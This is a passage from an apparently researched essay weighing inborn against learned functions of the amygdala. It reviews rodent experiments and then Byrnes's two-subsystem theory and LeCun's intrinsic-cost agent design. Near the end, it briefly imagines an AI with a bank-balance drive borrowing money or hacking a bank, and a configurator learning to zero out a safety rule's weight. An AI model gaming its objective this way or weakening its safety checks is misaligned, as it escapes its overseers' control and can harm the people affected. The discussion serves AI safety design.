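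It is harder to tell whether the outputs are inborn or learned. If activating the cells produces a suitable reaction, the connection to that reaction may be inborn. But researchers can label the cells only after the animal has experienced the stimulus, and that experience might already have strengthened the connection. The best interpretation is that the cells have a largely fixed output and that learning can add to their triggers.

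### Central amygdala cells and competing fears

A hungry animal may have to choose between a place where it once received a shock and a place that smells of a predator. The review *The Use of DREADDs to Deconstruct Behavior* describes a class of central amygdala cells that helps to settle such conflicts. Isosaka and colleagues (2015) gave these cells, which carry the serotonin receptor 5HT2A, an artificial receptor so that a drug could silence them without acting on their neighbours. Silencing them weakened learned fear and strengthened inborn fear.

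The two effects went in opposite directions, so the cells favour learned fear over inborn fear when they are active, rather than simply turning fear up or down. This resembles the arbitration that Woo and colleagues proposed for monkeys choosing between pictures and sides, except that here it is between two kinds of fear.

The result also makes it unlikely that these cells detect predators. Silencing them strengthened the inborn fear reaction, whereas silencing a predator detector should have weakened it, as silencing the cortical amygdala did. The trigger must therefore be somewhere else, and these cells normally restrain its effects. Their output seems to be inborn, since researchers can identify the cells by one receptor and predict how silencing them will change the balance. What activates them in ordinary life could be entirely learned. An animal that reliably remembers where danger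 lies might benefit from suppressing a cruder inborn alarm.

The central amygdala is an output station, but another set of its cells also helps to deliver the teaching signal. *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* describes experiments by Yu and colleagues on cells that contain the enzyme PKC-delta. An aversive outcome excites these cells, which promote fear learning, and the lateral amygdala needs their activity to respond to the outcome.

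The same review reports that, among central amygdala cells containing somatostatin, a small signalling molecule, unlearned stimuli excite about as many as they inhibit. Cells in the same genetic class can therefore behave quite differently, which complicates assigning each class a single job. Averaging over the whole class would hide this difference.

### Medial amygdala cells that respond to males

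The medial amygdala offers a more direct test, because researchers can identify some of its cells by genes that were active in the embryo. *Embryonic transcription factor expression in mice predicts medial amygdala neuronal identity* (Lischinsky, Sokolowski and colleagues, 2017) distinguished two pools of precursor cells in one region of the embryonic brain, one marked by the gene Dbx1 and the other by Foxp2. Both pools supply cells to the medial amygdala.

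Lischinsky, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptionally defined amygdala subpopulations play distinct roles in innate social behaviors*, asked whether the two groups have different roles in adult male mice. The cells are intermingled, but fewer than 2% belong to both groups. The researchers first recorded from males that had met no other mice except their mothers and littermates. They held each male's head still and moved an anaesthetised mouse toward him along a track, so differences in his behaviour could not explain differences in the cells' activity.

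The Foxp2 cells became more active in response to adult males but not to adult females, pups or objects. The Dbx1 cells responded to a broader range of social stimuli, and most strongly to females. Neither pattern required experience of fighting or mating.

The group then recorded from the Foxp2 cells of nine males at 25 days old, before mice reach puberty or begin to fight. These mice had lived alone since weaning at 21 days. During close contact, their Foxp2 cells already responded more to an adult male than to an adult female or a pup. The preference was weaker than in adults, and activity averaged over the whole session rose for females as well as males. As the mice grew older, the responses to females and pups declined and the cells became more selective.

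Activating the Foxp2 cells with a drug also made inexperienced males more likely to attack a male intruder. Four of ten attacked after an injection of salt solution, but all ten attacked after the drug. In a control group whose cells could not respond to the drug, four of eight attacked. The treatment did not increase attacks on pups or change sexual behaviour. In males that already fought regularly, silencing the Foxp2 cells delayed and reduced their attacks. Activating or silencing the Dbx1 cells had no significant effect on aggression, although these cells are almost three times as common.

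The Foxp2 cells therefore appear to combine an inborn trigger with a matching inborn output more clearly than any other cells in this section. They also change with experience. In males that had become fighters, the cells responded during 55% of investigations of another male, compared with 32% in inexperienced males, and the response began about twice as fast. But the cells' preference for males over other mice did not change significantly. Experience made an existing response faster and more reliable without giving the cells a new trigger. That is closer to Byrnes's example of a hypothalamic circuit with one adjustable number than to learning from scratch.

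One weakness is that the young mice already had experience of other mice. They had lived in the nest with an adult female and with pups, but never with an adult male. Their Foxp2 cells could have started out responding to every kind of mouse and then learned to ignore the familiar kinds. Rearing some litters with an adult male in the cage would test this. The inborn explanation is still better for now, because otherwise it would be a remarkable coincidence that the cells that remained responsive to males are also the ones that produce attacks on males.

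A second possibility is that the Foxp2 cells get their preference from a detector elsewhere. Lischinsky and colleagues stimulated fibres from the olfactory bulb in brain slices and found excitatory responses in only two of 23 Foxp2 cells, compared with 18 of 33 Dbx1 cells. The Foxp2 cells must therefore get most of their information about other mice after earlier processing. But tracing showed that their main inputs come from other parts of the amygdala and a closely related region nearby, with a moderate contribution from the hypothalamus. If there is a separate detector, it is probably within the amygdala or right beside it.

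The recordings also summed the activity of many cells. Lischinsky and colleagues acknowledge that some Foxp2 cells might process the smell of a male while others drive the attack. If so, both roles would be just as inborn, but "Foxp2 cell" would refer to a small circuit rather than one kind of detector.

### Which parts could still learn from scratch

Experiments on the cortical and medial amygdala contradict the claim that the whole amygdala learns from scratch. If a region's signals were useless until it had been trained, it could not be necessary for a mouse's first reaction to the fox odour TMT, and its cells should not favour adult males before the mouse had met one. The TMT finding is the stronger evidence, because a mouse has no obvious way to learn about that odour in the nest.

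The basolateral results fit the claim much better. *Olfactory Evaluation in Alzheimer’s Disease Model Mice*, a review of research on smell, similarly gives the basolateral part only a regulatory role in inborn fear, but calls it essential for memories that link odours with reward or harm. It gives the medial part a key role in inborn fear. The central part falls between the two. Its cells have predictable effects on behaviour but no proven inborn trigger for a particular danger.

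Byrnes could respond by moving the cortical and medial parts to the hardwired side of his division. This is reasonable given Swanson and Petrovich's argument that the amygdala isn't a single structure. He can also accept genetically defined subregions with fixed outputs, as long as learning determines what triggers them. But his claim would then cover only the basolateral amygdala and perhaps some of the central part, and he would need to justify drawing the boundary there.

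Inborn roles turn up both in tissue that resembles cortex and in tissue that resembles striatum, so a region cannot be assigned to the learned side just because it looks like either one. About 80% of the cortical amygdala cells that Howe and colleagues classified as neurons use glutamate, like most cells in the cortex. Most of the Foxp2 cells use GABA, like those in the striatum. Howe and colleagues' map of front and back cells suggests that a better guide is whether the wiring into and out of a region follows the same plan in every animal.

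Experience also shapes some responses in the hypothalamus. Lischinsky and colleagues cite recordings from a part of it that is essential for male aggression. In inexperienced males, the cells there that responded to males overlapped extensively with those that responded to females, and the two groups separated only after repeated contact with females. In this one comparison, the hypothalamic cells started out less selective than the amygdala cells and depended more on experience.

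Almost all of this evidence comes from mice, which depend on smell to identify one another. *Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks* describes a cortical amygdala in people too, but notes that its role in smell needs more research. Even if the human one has inborn triggers, they may be different odours, and they may account for less of what a person fears than of what a mouse fears.

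## Byrnes's proposal: fixed signals train learned evaluators

The cortical and medial amygdala contain inborn triggers, so Byrnes's claim that the amygdala learns can't apply to all of it. His theory explains how hardwired circuits could train the rest, and it is detailed enough to check against the experiments on shocks, rewards and robots. He published it in 2022 as a series of online posts about brain-like AI and revised parts of it as recently as June 2026.

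### Hardwired rules and random beginnings

Byrnes's Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Genes specify its learning rules, its overall wiring plan and settings such as learning rates. Its adjustable connections start at random values, so at first its outputs might only make the animal twitch.

The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes compares it to the part of a tax program that lists specific rules, such as which forms to attach for California. One rule in the brain might raise goosebumps when the body is cold. Another might make an underfed animal feel hungry, start rewarding its cortex for finding food, and reduce its fertility.

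These circuits can act alone, as when a mouse runs from an expanding shadow. They also send training signals to the Learning Subsystem, hence the name "steering". *Two subsystems* uses those signals to explain why squirrels and people want different things even though they have broadly similar learning machinery. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while a person's might reward gaining social status.

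Byrnes rejects the "triune brain" theory of popular science, which has three layers with a lizard brain at the bottom and a rational cortex on top, though his proposal sounds a little like it. One of his reasons is that the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers. He thinks learning and steering circuits have existed side by side for at least half a billion years.

### The short-term predictor

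Suppose that a golfer often gets hit in the face half a second after somebody shouts "Fore!" Before long the shout alone makes the golfer flinch. Byrnes attributes this to a short-term predictor, a circuit with three kinds of connection:

- The context is everything the circuit can use as a clue, such as sounds, sights, places and thoughts. Most of it can be irrelevant.
- The output is the circuit's prediction, which in this case triggers a flinch.
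- The supervisor is the signal that arrives when the blow lands, and it tells the circuit what its output should have been a moment earlier.

In the simplest version, the circuit tracks which context signals tend to be active about 0.3 seconds before the supervisor and strengthens only their connections to the output. Each connection therefore changes according to the activity and timing of the context, output and supervisor signals.

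Fear conditioning fits this description. The tone is one context signal among many, the output leads to freezing, and the shock produces the supervisory signal through the PAG.

A hardwired flinching circuit would work from birth, whereas the predictor has to learn from at least one blow. But the predictor can learn cues that none of the animal's ancestors met, such as the low ceiling of a particular cave. It can also use learned ideas, such as the golfer's knowledge that a game is going on. Byrnes expects brains to have both kinds of circuit.

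### Deferring and overriding

Digestion goes faster if the body releases enzymes before the food arrives, but a warning of 0.3 seconds is too short to help much. To get earlier warnings, Byrnes adds a loop in which the predictor sends its output to a circuit in the Steering Subsystem. That circuit can do one of two things with the output.

If the steering circuit has good evidence of its own, it overrides the predictor. When there is food in the mouth and too little enzyme, the circuit sets enzyme production high, whatever the prediction was. When production has been high for a long time and no food has come, the circuit sets production low. Either way, it also sends the new value back to the predictor as the correct answer.

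If the steering circuit has no evidence, it defers to the predictor. The body produces the predicted amount, and a copy of that prediction returns to the predictor as the correct answer.

During deferral, the predictor's own output serves as its training target. While that output stays constant, the error is zero and the circuit learns nothing. But when a person walking down a street decides to have lunch, the output jumps. The new, higher output becomes the correct answer for the moment just before, and the predictor adjusts its response to the context that was active then. After enough meals, the best the predictor can do is to output the value of the next override as soon as the context gives any basis for predicting it.

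This is a form of the temporal-difference learning described at the start, in which value spread backward from the food to the light to the tone. The method is known to learn slowly over long delays. If a prediction can move back only 0.3 seconds at a time, a person planning a holiday a month away would need roughly 10 million earlier holidays to learn from. Byrnes answers that some of the context lasts. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus to the restaurant and still active at the first bite of the sandwich, so a single lunch could be enough to connect it with enzymes. This is reasonable, but it means that most of the foresight comes from the cortex, which must already have formed the idea of lunch, and that the predictor learns only what that idea is a sign of.

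Byrnes illustrates overriding with a story from the therapist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. A teacher had him stand on top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about fifteen minutes, and then the fear suddenly disappeared for good. Byrnes suggests that Burns's brainstem eventually cut off a draining alarm that nothing had justified, and that this override retrained the fear predictors in his amygdala.

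The suddenness fits this explanation, because a predictor whose context stays the same should maintain its output until an override arrives, whereas ordinary extinction would make the fear fade gradually. But the evidence is one man's memory of his schooldays. The explanation also shares a weakness with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. If retraining erases the old fear, it is hard to see why animals relearn an extinguished fear so quickly.

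### Adding up pain or predicting the next pain

The Steering Subsystem also produces an overall judgment of whether the animal's current thought or plan is good. Byrnes calls this judgment valence, and the predictor of valence is his critic. The critic keeps a cold person walking upstairs to fetch a sweater. For thirty seconds nothing pleasant happens, but the critic's output is positive and the steering circuits defer to it. When the person puts on the sweater, the steering circuits respond to the warmth by overriding the critic's output.

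Byrnes's critic differs from the textbook one in what it predicts. The textbook critic estimates the sum of all future rewards, while his estimates only the next override. Leaving out the discount factor, the two targets are:

summed reward: target = r + V(next)

next override: target = r if there is an override, otherwise V(next)

Suppose a stubbed toe registers a pain of −1 every ten seconds. One kind of stub hurts for 20 seconds and registers twice, and another hurts for 40 seconds and registers four times. The two feel different from the start, so a predictor can tell them apart. After plenty of experience, it makes the following predictions.

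| Just before | Summed reward, 20 seconds | Summed reward, 40 seconds | Next override, 20 seconds | Next override, 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pain | −2 | −4 | −1 | −1 |
| Second pain | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Third pain | – | −2 | – | −1 |
| Fourth pain | – | −1 | – | −1 |

The summing predictor learns that the longer pain is twice as bad. The other predictor learns −1 for both, because each new pain replaces the previous target instead of adding to it.

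Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to the second. His evidence is from his own experience: he does not think of 40 seconds of toe pain as twice as bad as 20 seconds, and five minutes later he could not say which was which. He connects this with the peak-end rule in psychology, according to which people judge a past experience mostly by its most intense moment and its end.

This evidence is weak because it concerns how bad a pain seems afterwards, and only how bad a predictor expects the pain to be can distinguish the two rules. Byrnes does not insist on the point. He expects that neither rule is exactly right, and he notes that each can reproduce the other's results if the reward can depend on the current value. He also thinks a real steering circuit probably blends the predictor's output with its own evidence instead of switching between them.

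When there is only one outcome, the two rules give the same result. Byrnes's example is AlphaGo, a program for playing Go whose only reward came at the end of each game. Most of the experiments on shocks and juice described so far also delivered a single outcome per trial, so they cannot show which rule the amygdala follows. An experimenter could test this by pairing one tone with a single shock and another with four equal shocks spaced ten seconds apart. If amygdala cells responded much more to the second tone, that would count against Byrnes's rule.

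The difference matters more when an outcome is mixed. If a rat gets a pellet and then, ten seconds later, a shock, a predictor of the next override should learn that the cue for the pellet is simply good. Byrnes considers a human version, in which eating a jelly bean means that a monster will bite your arm off tomorrow. He answers that people refuse the jelly bean because they think about tomorrow, and the thought of the monster has a strongly negative valence. That explanation works for someone who can keep the later outcome in mind, but an animal that cannot should be easy to fool, which seems testable.

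### Why genes cannot attach reactions to learned ideas

Byrnes's main argument for this arrangement is that genes cannot wire an innate reaction to a pattern that the cortex has to learn. A mouse needs to run from an expanding dark shape the first time it sees one. The visual cortex is good at recognising things, but on Byrnes's view it starts out with no stored patterns and learns them from whatever the mouse happens to see. It may never learn a pattern for expanding dark shapes. If it does, the pattern will involve different cells in different mice, so the genes cannot specify which cells to connect to the escape circuit.

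The detector has to be somewhere that does not learn from scratch, and for vision Byrnes proposes the superior colliculus. He concludes that a brain needs two systems for each sense. Vision has the visual cortex and the superior colliculus, and taste has an area of cortex and a nucleus in the medulla. Byrnes argues that each system does something the other cannot. Hardwired circuits can recognise a few things from birth, while learned ones can recognise the smell of one particular tree. The neuroscientist David Linden, in *The Accidental Mind*, instead treats the duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design.

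The same problem arises in reverse when a learned idea has to trigger a hardwired reaction. The thought of kittens shivering in the rain can make someone cry, although no gene refers to kittens or rain. Thought Assessors provide the link, and one of them predicts crying. It receives a signal from the crying circuit whenever the person cries, and over the years it learns which activity in the cortex tends to come first. The genes only have to connect the assessor's output to the crying circuit and run a signal back, without identifying the cells that represent kittens.

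Byrnes calls the full set of outputs a scorecard. It reduces any thought, however novel, to a fixed list of predictions about things like sweetness, pain, goosebumps and valence. Hardwired circuits can use the list because its entries are in the same place in everyone.

The argument is sound, but it only establishes what follows if a region learns from scratch. Anatomists still have to find out which regions do. This matters for smell. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes lists the piriform cortex and the amygdala as learned processors of smell, and says the Steering Subsystem seems to have its own access through the necklace glomeruli, an obscure group of clusters in the olfactory bulb. But mice almost stopped avoiding TMT, a fox odour, when Root and colleagues silenced the bulb's fibres in the cortical amygdala, which suggests that this separate route is not enough for that smell.

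So for at least one important odour, the inborn route runs through the amygdala. This counts more against how Byrnes classifies brain regions than against his reasoning, because smell signals go to fixed locations in the cortical amygdala but not in the piriform cortex. Byrnes also points out that fruit flies send odour signals to two places, a learning region called the mushroom body and another called the lateral horn. The cortical amygdala may be the mouse's counterpart of the lateral horn, in which case he has wrongly classed it as a learning region.

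### Predictors that start with useful weights

One reader of the series asked why a predictor must start with random connections. Evolution could set some of the weights in advance. The circuit would then make a newborn animal flinch at an approaching object, protecting it as a hardwired circuit would, and would still improve with experience.

The reader also offered some cases that don't fit the proposal easily. A newborn Virginia opossum, after a gestation of less than two weeks, climbs into its mother's pouch and attaches itself to one of 13 teats. This behavior looks too complicated for a simple reflex, and the newborn has had hardly any time to learn it. Four-month-old infants also seem to match the made-up words "bouba" and "kiki" with rounded and spiky shapes, as people commonly do, though the reader acknowledged that the study tested only 12 infants and excluded another 13.

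Byrnes does not think that any part of the brain works this way, but he has no strong objection in principle. He suggests a possible example in the fruit fly, where certain output cells of the mushroom body receive some signals that seem to skip its usual random mixing. He replies that a newborn opossum's brainstem could guide it along a smell gradient and turn it at random when it meets an obstacle. Rats that lose their cortex in infancy appear to suckle normally, though he admits that they still have other parts of the Learning Subsystem. Those parts include the amygdala, so the rats are not evidence either way about preset weights there. He suspects that sharp objects and harsh noises both set off unpleasant brainstem reactions in infants, which every baby could learn from.

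He replies more generally that preset weights would make "learning from scratch" false without affecting what he cares about. The brain would still need learning rules and supervisors. Almost all the information in an adult's network would still come from experience, and it would still be impossible to predict from the genes what any particular cell would come to represent.

This is a fair defence of his conclusions about AI, but a weaker defence of his claim about the amygdala, because that dispute is about the initial weights. An amygdala predictor with a preset connection from fox odour to avoidance would be an inborn threat detector, even if experience could later retrain it. Preset weights are most plausible in places like the cortical amygdala, where inputs arrive at fixed locations. Byrnes's claim is stronger for predictors that get their context from a learned region such as the piriform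 cortex.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge best illustrates why the brain would have many predictors instead of a single critic that learns how good everything is. Byrnes describes the experiment in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024).

The rats had never been short of salt. In a test cage, a small stick came out of the wall and a sound played for eight seconds. Then a device sprayed extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats hated it and soon treated the stick itself as something bad, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

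The researchers then injected the rats with two chemicals that produce the sensation of severe salt deprivation. The next time the stick came out, without the spray, the rats went straight over, jumped on it and gnawed it. They had never needed salt before and had always found the spray disgusting.

A critic that stores one value per cue could not do this. If the stick's value is −9 before the injection, it is still −9 afterward, because the injection changes the rat's body but not the stored number. The rat should therefore keep away. Since no salt water comes, the critic can only learn that the stick now leads to nothing, which would raise the value toward zero but never above it.

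Now suppose that a Thought Assessor predicts salt, and that a steering circuit weighs the prediction by the body's current need:

valence = need for salt × predicted salt

If the stick produces a prediction of 0.9 and the need is −10 in a well-fed rat, the valence is −9. The injection changes the need to +10, and the valence immediately becomes +9. The predictor doesn't have to learn anything new, because the hardwired circuit contains the rule that salt is good for a body that lacks it. A rat can die of salt deficiency, so it is much better off not having to learn that rule by trial and error.

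Even a rat with a good model of the world would need such a predictor. The model might let it foresee the taste of salt, but nothing in the rat's experience indicates that the taste will now be pleasant. For the rat to tell that, its expectation of salt has to reach a circuit that registers its need for salt.

Losing a set of predictors for specific foods could also explain why Kazama and Bachevalier's lesioned monkeys were slow to give up objects paired with a food they no longer wanted. But the salt rats' behaviour does not show where in the brain the salt predictor was, so it could be outside the amygdala.

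### When bodily need does not change behaviour

Animals do not always adjust this well. Byrnes contrasts the salt rats with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty preferred the lever.

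Byrnes attributes the difference to two ways a change in the body can change behaviour. In the salt experiment, the assessors' output stayed the same, but the steering circuits responded to it differently. The thirsty rats had to rely on the valence predictor, which accounts for thirst only after learning from experience that sugar water is good for a thirsty rat.

Byrnes thinks the steering circuits had no prediction of drinking to use because the delay was too long. The stick came out seconds before the salt, whereas a rat that presses a lever still has to walk to the food or drink and open a flap. He proposes that predictions of bodily events fade quickly with time and distraction, while predictions of valence last much longer.

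Balleine's early results support this. Rats that had learned to press the lever while hungry still pressed it eagerly when full, but did not open the flap. Rats trained while full pressed slowly once they were hungry, but opened the flap often. The action nearest the food followed the body's needs immediately, while the more distant action followed old habits. The smell of food at the flap could have caused this, but later experiments that varied the distance more carefully supported the same conclusion.

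Dickinson also gave an example from his own life. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he happily set out to buy more watermelon, felt ill only when he saw it on the stall, and gagged when he put it in his mouth. In January 2026 Byrnes added a note saying that he had oversimplified. After that second experience, even thinking of watermelon when none was nearby would probably have made Dickinson feel sick, so at least some bodily predictions in people must reach further ahead than the theory allowed. Byrnes suggests that one set of nausea predictors may have trained another.

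An earlier experiment is harder for the theory to explain. In 1983 Dickinson and a colleague found that rats made to feel short of salt immediately pressed a lever more, even though the salt water had been some distance from the lever. The theory can still account for this because of a comparison between two groups. The lever had opened the door to the salt water for one group, while for the other it had opened the door to plain water and the salt door had opened by itself. Both groups pressed equally often. Byrnes infers that the rats associated salt with the cage as a whole, which made them generally eager to do something, and that pressing the lever was the obvious thing to do.

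He also offers another explanation of the salt experiment. Ordinary rats may run slightly short of salt from time to time, and their feed tastes slightly salty. If so, they might have learned from these mild shortages that salt is good when they lack it, and the valence predictor could have generalised this to severe salt deprivation. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking. This explanation would not need a separate salt predictor, so the experiment supports his theory but does not prove it.

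Byrnes has marked *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, his earlier attempt to explain the same experiment, as out of date and full of mistakes. His willingness to revise is a good sign, but it also means the details are unsettled.

### Small groups of cells in the central amygdala

Byrnes places most Thought Assessors in what he calls the extended striatum, which includes the striatum proper and the striatum-like parts of the amygdala. The valence predictor takes up a large share of this region, perhaps a fifth in rodents. There are also dozens to hundreds of visceral predictors, his term for those that predict bodily events, and they share small areas in the amygdala, the lateral septum and the outer part of the nucleus accumbens.

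This makes his view of the amygdala more specific than the phrase "learned critic" suggests. He places the main critic mostly elsewhere in the striatum, and he thinks the amygdala contains narrow predictors that each estimate one bodily reaction.

Byrnes claims that the central amygdala should contain dozens of small groups of cells whose positions are determined by genes. Each group would send its output to its own target in the hypothalamus or brainstem and receive a supervisor signal, often from the same target. One group might always be the goosebumps group, but what triggers goosebumps would differ from person to person.

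The evidence for the three parts of this claim is uneven. It is strongest for inborn outputs, notably from the 5HT2A cells that shift the balance between inborn and learned fear. The mixed responses among somatostatin-containing cells would also make sense if one genetic class included several of Byrnes's groups. But this explanation is convenient, because almost any variety within a class could be attributed to groups that nobody has yet identified.

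Some evidence supports the idea that supervisor signals come back from the region that receives the evaluator's output. The central amygdala sends fibres to the ventrolateral PAG, and dopamine cells there connect back to it and respond less to a shock with each cue-shock pairing. This loop is very close to what Byrnes describes, since he expects dopamine to carry supervisor signals. The parabrachial nucleus also sends pain signals straight to the central amygdala, though the experiments on that route did not involve dopamine.

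Nobody has shown that each output has its own supervisor. If Byrnes's theory is right, an animal with one supervisor blocked during training should learn, for example, to freeze at the tone but not to release stress hormones. The experiments on fear conditioning mostly measured a single reaction, so they cannot distinguish dozens of separate teaching signals from one general signal that something bad has happened.

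Byrnes cites reports of dopamine cells that fire in bursts when something unpleasant occurs. He thinks four of the five regions these cells reach contain visceral assessors. The exception is the tail of the striatum, which he thinks needs a different explanation. Zafiri and colleagues found a dopamine signal there that moved from the shock to the tone during learning, which is a problem for his account.

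Byrnes cites a study by Lischinsky and colleagues of two genetically defined groups of cells as evidence that triggers are learned. But the study's Foxp2 cells are in the medial amygdala and responded more strongly to males before the mice had met any, so they support his claim that outputs are inborn and count against his claim that triggers are learned. To show that triggers are learned in the central amygdala, researchers would need to compare what activates one small group of cells there across animals with different histories, and no experiment has done this.

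Two other findings from earlier experiments are hard to reconcile with Byrnes's proposal. First, fear conditioning changes synapses in the lateral amygdala, which is cortex-like, while his assessors are mostly striatum-like cells. The lateral amygdala might contain assessors, since he allows that some cells in the cortex resemble them, or it could supply context to the central amygdala, but he would have to say which. Second, stimulating the dorsal PAG made rats flee only if their amygdala was intact. If the Steering Subsystem can run an escape by itself, the amygdala shouldn't be needed, unless the flight home was partly learned.

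Paton and colleagues' value cells could fit Byrnes's proposal, since they may have been narrow predictors of drinking or of a puff of air. Costa and colleagues' results are harder to fit, because damage to the amygdala impaired learning about juice more than damage to the ventral striatum did. Byrnes could say that the steering circuits use the amygdala's prediction of juice when they set the valence, but the visceral predictors would have to strongly influence ordinary choices to explain the size of the effect.

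### What neuroscientists make of it

Byrnes presents his anatomy as tentative. He says he has no very solid evidence either way about the groups in the central amygdala and has not simulated the loop between predictor and steering circuit. In 2024 he rewrote much of the neuroanatomy, explaining that he had been confused about many things two years earlier. He made one change after the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw persuaded him that certain recordings of varied dopamine responses, which Byrnes had used as evidence for separate supervisors, had another explanation. The correction matters because variety among dopamine signals is one of the few things that could directly support the theory.

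Byrnes says that opinion on the broader idea is divided. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly has endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. The closest match Byrnes has found to his whole scheme is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), by George Ellis and Mark Solms, which separates "hard-wired" from "soft-wired" parts of the brain along nearly the same line. Other researchers believe that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. Byrnes thinks Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Joshua Tenenbaum would probably reject his view.

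### A Steering Subsystem for a machine

In a machine built on this plan, programmers would write the Steering Subsystem and the rest would learn. *Two subsystems* sorts what they might write into three categories. First, some drives may be necessary for intelligence, such as a tendency to attend to human speech or, at least early in training, curiosity. Second, human social instincts, such as sympathy and guilt, are useful for safety but apparently not for intelligence, since some people who largely lack them are highly capable. Third, programmers could invent drives that no animal has had, such as a drive to increase a bank balance.

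Byrnes expects most programmers to invent drives, because that is the quickest way to get useful work out of a machine. A drive to increase a bank balance, for example, would work well until the machine became capable enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website. He thinks a drive to do what the supervisor wants would be better, but nobody knows how to write one.

Part of the difficulty is that programmers would be in much the same position as the genes. "What my supervisor wants" is a learned idea, so its place in the machine's network would depend on training, and code written beforehand could not point to it. Evolution got around this by giving each predictor a training signal that hardwired circuits could compute, such as a signal from the tongue indicating salt in the mouth. Programmers would need an equally dependable signal for something much harder to detect.

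## LeCun's proposal: a fixed cost module likened to the amygdala

A machine built on Byrnes's plan would need a hand-written evaluator for something as hard to detect as a supervisor's wishes. LeCun made a hand-written evaluator central to his own design in 2022. His article, which he calls a position paper, describes what each part of an agent should do but does not show that the whole design works. He says almost none of the individual ideas are new and that his contribution is mainly how he combines them.

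### The parts of the agent

The agent's perception module turns signals from its sensors into an estimate of the state of the world. Its world model predicts how an action would change that state. The cost module gives each state a discomfort score, which LeCun calls energy, and the actor looks for actions that keep this score low. A short-term memory stores states and their scores, and a module called the configurator adjusts all the others for the task at hand.

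The score for a state has two parts, each of which is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + …

TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

IC is the fixed intrinsic cost, and TC is the trainable critic's estimate of future intrinsic cost. The configurator sets the weights u and v. For a robot, LeCun suggests intrinsic terms for excessive force on its body, dangerous heat and low battery, and others for curiosity, the company of humans and the pain of others.

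### One planning step

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the state after each one, and the cost module scores every predicted state. The cost of the plan is generally the sum of these scores:

F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

Suppose a household robot has a low battery, and its charger is across the kitchen. The table shows made-up scores for three plans, each three actions long.

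| Plan | Intrinsic cost at each step | Critic's estimate at each step | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight past the hot stove | 9, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 9 |
| Go around the table | 2, 2, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 5 |
| Stay put | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 12 |

On intrinsic cost alone, staying put would be the best option, with a score of 3, because the battery will not run out within three steps. But the critic has learned that a robot idling on a low battery usually loses power later, and its estimates give the route around the table the lowest cost.

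All the modules are differentiable, so the agent can calculate how a small change to any action would change F. The actor uses this information to revise its plan until it finds one with a low cost. It then carries out only the first action (or the first few) and plans again from new sensor readings.

Planning this way is slow, and the agent can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore adds a fast mode, in which a separate network learns to imitate the planner's choices. Once trained, this network picks actions directly, without using the world model or the cost module.

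### How the critic learns

The intrinsic cost module stores a record of each state in memory, along with the time and the state's intrinsic cost. To train the critic, the agent retrieves an old state and the intrinsic cost from some time δ later. It then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between that cost and the critic's estimate:

loss = (IC(state at time τ + δ) − TC(state at time τ))²

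If the critic's estimate was 3 when the robot was idling on a low battery at noon, and the intrinsic cost ten minutes later was 8, the loss is the squared difference, 25. Training moves the estimate toward 8.

LeCun's critic learns only from recorded costs, whereas the temporal-difference critic described earlier includes its own next estimate in its target. LeCun presents his critic as the simplest version and allows for others that predict a discounted total of future costs. If δ is shorter than the plan, the formula for F counts some discomfort twice when used with the simple version, because the critic and the world model both predict it. Reinforcement learning programs often avoid this by using the critic only for the last predicted state.

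The records can include states that the world model imagined, so the critic could learn to avoid a fall before the robot ever falls. This works only if the fixed module scores imagined states correctly.

### Why the intrinsic cost must not change

LeCun says the intrinsic cost must be closed to learning and to outside modification, to prevent "a kind of behavioral collapse or an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He does not elaborate, but a collapse could happen if training were able to alter the intrinsic cost to reduce discomfort. The easiest change would be to make every state score low, and the robot would then rate a fire as comfortable.

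LeCun would also rather give an agent fixed objectives than program its behaviour directly, because a programmed behaviour can fail when conditions change, while an agent with a fixed objective can look for another way to meet it.

But the configurator sets the weights on the rules, so their influence can change even if the rules themselves don't. A safety rule with a weight of zero would not affect any plan. LeCun is aware of this danger and suggests that the configurator should only adjust the weights, since more complex control could make the basic drives hard to manage. He leaves open how the configurator would learn to set subgoals, so it is unclear what would stop it from learning to lower the weight on a safety rule.

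Closing the module to outside modification has a drawback too. If the developers get a rule wrong, they cannot correct it.

### Where the amygdala fits

LeCun first compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala. Later he matches the intrinsic cost with reward structures in the basal ganglia, among which he includes the amygdala, and the critic with parts of the prefrontal cortex. But when he discusses emotion, he attributes pain, pleasure and hunger to something like the intrinsic cost, and fear and elation to something like the critic. If the amygdala produces fear, it would correspond to the critic under this division.

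We can reduce the conflict by separating inborn fears from learned ones. Most of the "instinctive fears" on LeCun's list measure something already happening to the robot, such as excessive force, and are closer to pain than to fear. He also wants the cost to be high near fire, which would be an inborn warning. Fears the agent learns from experience would then belong to the critic.

This is a sensible division, but the amygdala has parts on both sides of it. The basolateral part, which uses signals that start in the midbrain to learn fear of a tone, resembles the critic. The cortical part, which a mouse needs in order to avoid fox odour without training, is closer to the intrinsic cost. For pain itself, the PAG and the parabrachial nucleus match the intrinsic cost better than any part of the amygdala does.

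LeCun describes his parallels with the brain as somewhat speculative, and his design does not depend on the comparison with the amygdala. Every formula above would be the same if he had named the hypothalamus instead.

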